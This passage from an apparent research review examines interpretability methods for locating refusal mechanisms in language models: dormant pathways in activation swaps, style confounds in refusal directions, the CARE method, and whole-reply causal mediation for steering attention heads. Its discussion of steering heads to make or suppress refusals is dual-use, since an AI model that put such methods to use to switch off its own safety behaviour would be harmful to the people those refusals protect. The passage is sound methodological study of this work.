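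| What they swapped | Inside the MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole activation didn't help at all. MLPs have many such directions. This one compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

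The residual stream is safer, because every update to a token passes through it and no direction in it is invisible to all later components. (For the residual stream, "ignored" in the table means ignored by three attention heads that are important for this task.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the ignored part is an unfair test. Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction often includes some of this variation. They apply the test to the third unit of the tiny network, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

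This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The formula for a swap requires a direction of length 1, and when the remainder is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore reduces the loss, although the reply states that it would increase it. The genuine direction then passes the test, but so does the misleading one, because the network has a single output and whatever remains of any direction must point along the output weights, (0, 2, 1). The example shows how a dormant pathway works, but it is too simple to show whether the test can detect one.

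Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 evidence because the trained direction in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion," because Wu and colleagues regard dormant pathways as a normal part of how a network represents information. That view is reasonable for studying what a network can do, but researchers who want to explain why a model refused an ordinary request need to find pathways that ordinary requests use. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, because Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov and colleagues add that the effect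 seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset.

Among the refusal experiments, the OLMo rank sweep is fairly unlikely to mislead, because its subspace was not found by gradient-based training and had less effect than the whole activation. Gradient searches for refusal directions, such as the one by Wollschläger and colleagues, are more likely to mislead.

### Directions that fail on new data

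A direction can also succeed by tracking something that happens to accompany harm in one dataset. Suppose harm adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation and role-play adds 2 to the second. If 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones use role-play, the average activation is (1, 1.8) for harmful prompts and (0, 0.2) for harmless ones, and their difference is (1, 1.6).

| Prompt | Activation | Score along (1, 1.6) |
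|---|---|---|
| Harmful, role-play | (1, 2) | 4.2 |
| Harmless, role-play | (0, 2) | 3.2 |
| Harmful, direct | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Harmless, direct | (0, 0) | 0 |

A threshold of 2.1, halfway between the two groups' average scores, classifies 90% of these prompts correctly, but it does so by detecting role-play. If the proportions are reversed in a new dataset, so that most harmful prompts are direct and most harmless ones use role-play, accuracy falls to 10%.

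Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested directions under this kind of change in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*. For refusals, they used harmful and harmless prompts in two styles, either direct or using role-play, hypothetical scenarios or disguised wording. Style strongly predicted harmfulness in the training data, but they weakened, removed or reversed this relationship in the test data.

They point out that a direction may also fail because the model represents the same concept differently in different contexts. Keeping only what is constant across contexts would remove the influence of role-play, but it would also discard real information about harm. Their method, CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction), therefore learns a shared direction w₀ and a perpendicular direction w_z for each context z. The score for an activation h is

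w₀·h + w_z·h + b,

where b is a constant. For example, suppose harm lies along (1, 0) in direct prompts and (0, 1) in role-play. With w₀ = (0.71, 0.71), the context directions are (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Adding each to w₀ gives about (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4), which point the right way in each context. When the context is unknown, a researcher can use w₀ alone.

Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE on refusals, toxicity and grammar, using four models in total. When the relationship between context and label changed, CARE measured the concepts more accurately than standard directions or methods that look for a single constant direction. Its directions also still worked for steering, and the shared direction transferred to contexts absent from the training data.

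CARE always produces a separate direction for each context, so a separate direction is no evidence that the model represents harm differently in that context. Both parts of the score have length 1, so the combined direction is 45 degrees from the shared one even if the model's representation hardly varies across contexts. Karlekar and colleagues use a separate diagnostic to check whether the context directions carry information about the concept.

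Comparing contexts also cannot remove a confound that all of them share. If a model refuses most harmful prompts in both styles, the shared direction might represent refusal instead of harm. When enough prompts are available, a simpler way to remove the style confound is to balance style across the harmful and harmless prompts. If half of each set in the example used role-play, the averages would be (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their difference, (1, 0), would represent only harm.

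### Judging a long reply by its opening

Karlekar and colleagues measured how steering affects refusals mainly by comparing the probabilities of standard refusing and complying openings, although they also had a language model judge full replies. Comparing openings has much the same weakness as phrase matching, because it depends on how a reply begins.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, instead measure the effect on a whole reply. In one of their examples, two requests ask for instructions to plant a bomb and to plant a flower. They first record the model's full reply to each. They then run the model on the flower request, replace the output of one attention head with its output from the bomb request, and calculate

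log P(reply to the bomb request) − log P(reply to the flower request).

A higher value means the head does more to make the refusal likely in place of the helpful answer. The log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so every token can contribute. The difference without the swap is the same for every head, so the researchers can rank the heads without subtracting it.

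They then steered the highest-ranked heads in three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. A steered reply counted as a success only if a language model gave it top marks for relevance, fluency and the intended change, which excludes gibberish. On refusals, the success rate averaged 34% across the three models and three steering methods, compared with 23% for heads chosen by linear readouts and 18% for random heads. These averages include many settings in which the steering was too weak or too strong. With the best settings, 40% to 80% of replies to new harmless prompts were successes.

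Setting each head's output to zero, instead of copying it from the other request, did no better than choosing heads at random, at 18%. One would expect this if zero is an artificial value for many heads, or if other heads compensate for the zeroed head.

A score computed over the whole reply can still depend mostly on the opening. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", the next few words are easy to predict with or without the swap. Suppose a swap raises the probability of the first token from 0.01 to 0.5 and the log probability of each of the next 19 tokens by 0.05. The first token then adds 3.9 to the total log probability, and the other 19 together add 0.95. Reporting each token's contribution would show how much the score depends on the opening.

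The comparison with readouts and random heads also doesn't test whether scoring the whole reply is better than scoring only its first token. The judge assessed whether the new reply was more hesitant than the original, so it could have counted a cautious but helpful answer as a refusal.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that, for some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering a chosen few. So even when steering a few well-chosen heads produces a complete, proper refusal, this doesn't show that the refusal normally depends on those heads.

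### Controls for each fault

| Fault | Designs most exposed | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Another cause takes over | Ablation, attribution patching, swaps of single components | Remove candidates together and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones |
| Different vectors have the same effect | Steering, especially with trained vectors | Test something other than refusal that the named concept should change |
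| The intervention uses unnatural values | Steering, ablation, scaling of features | Use values from a matched prompt |
| A swap opens a dormant pathway | Partial swaps, especially of trained directions inside MLPs | Compare with a swap of the whole activation, and repeat in the residual stream |
| The direction tracks a feature of the dataset | Differences between averages, linear readouts, concepts recovered from behaviour | Balance the prompts, then test on data where the feature and harm no longer go together |
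| The opening misrepresents the reply | First-token scores, phrase matching | Score the whole reply and have people check a sample |
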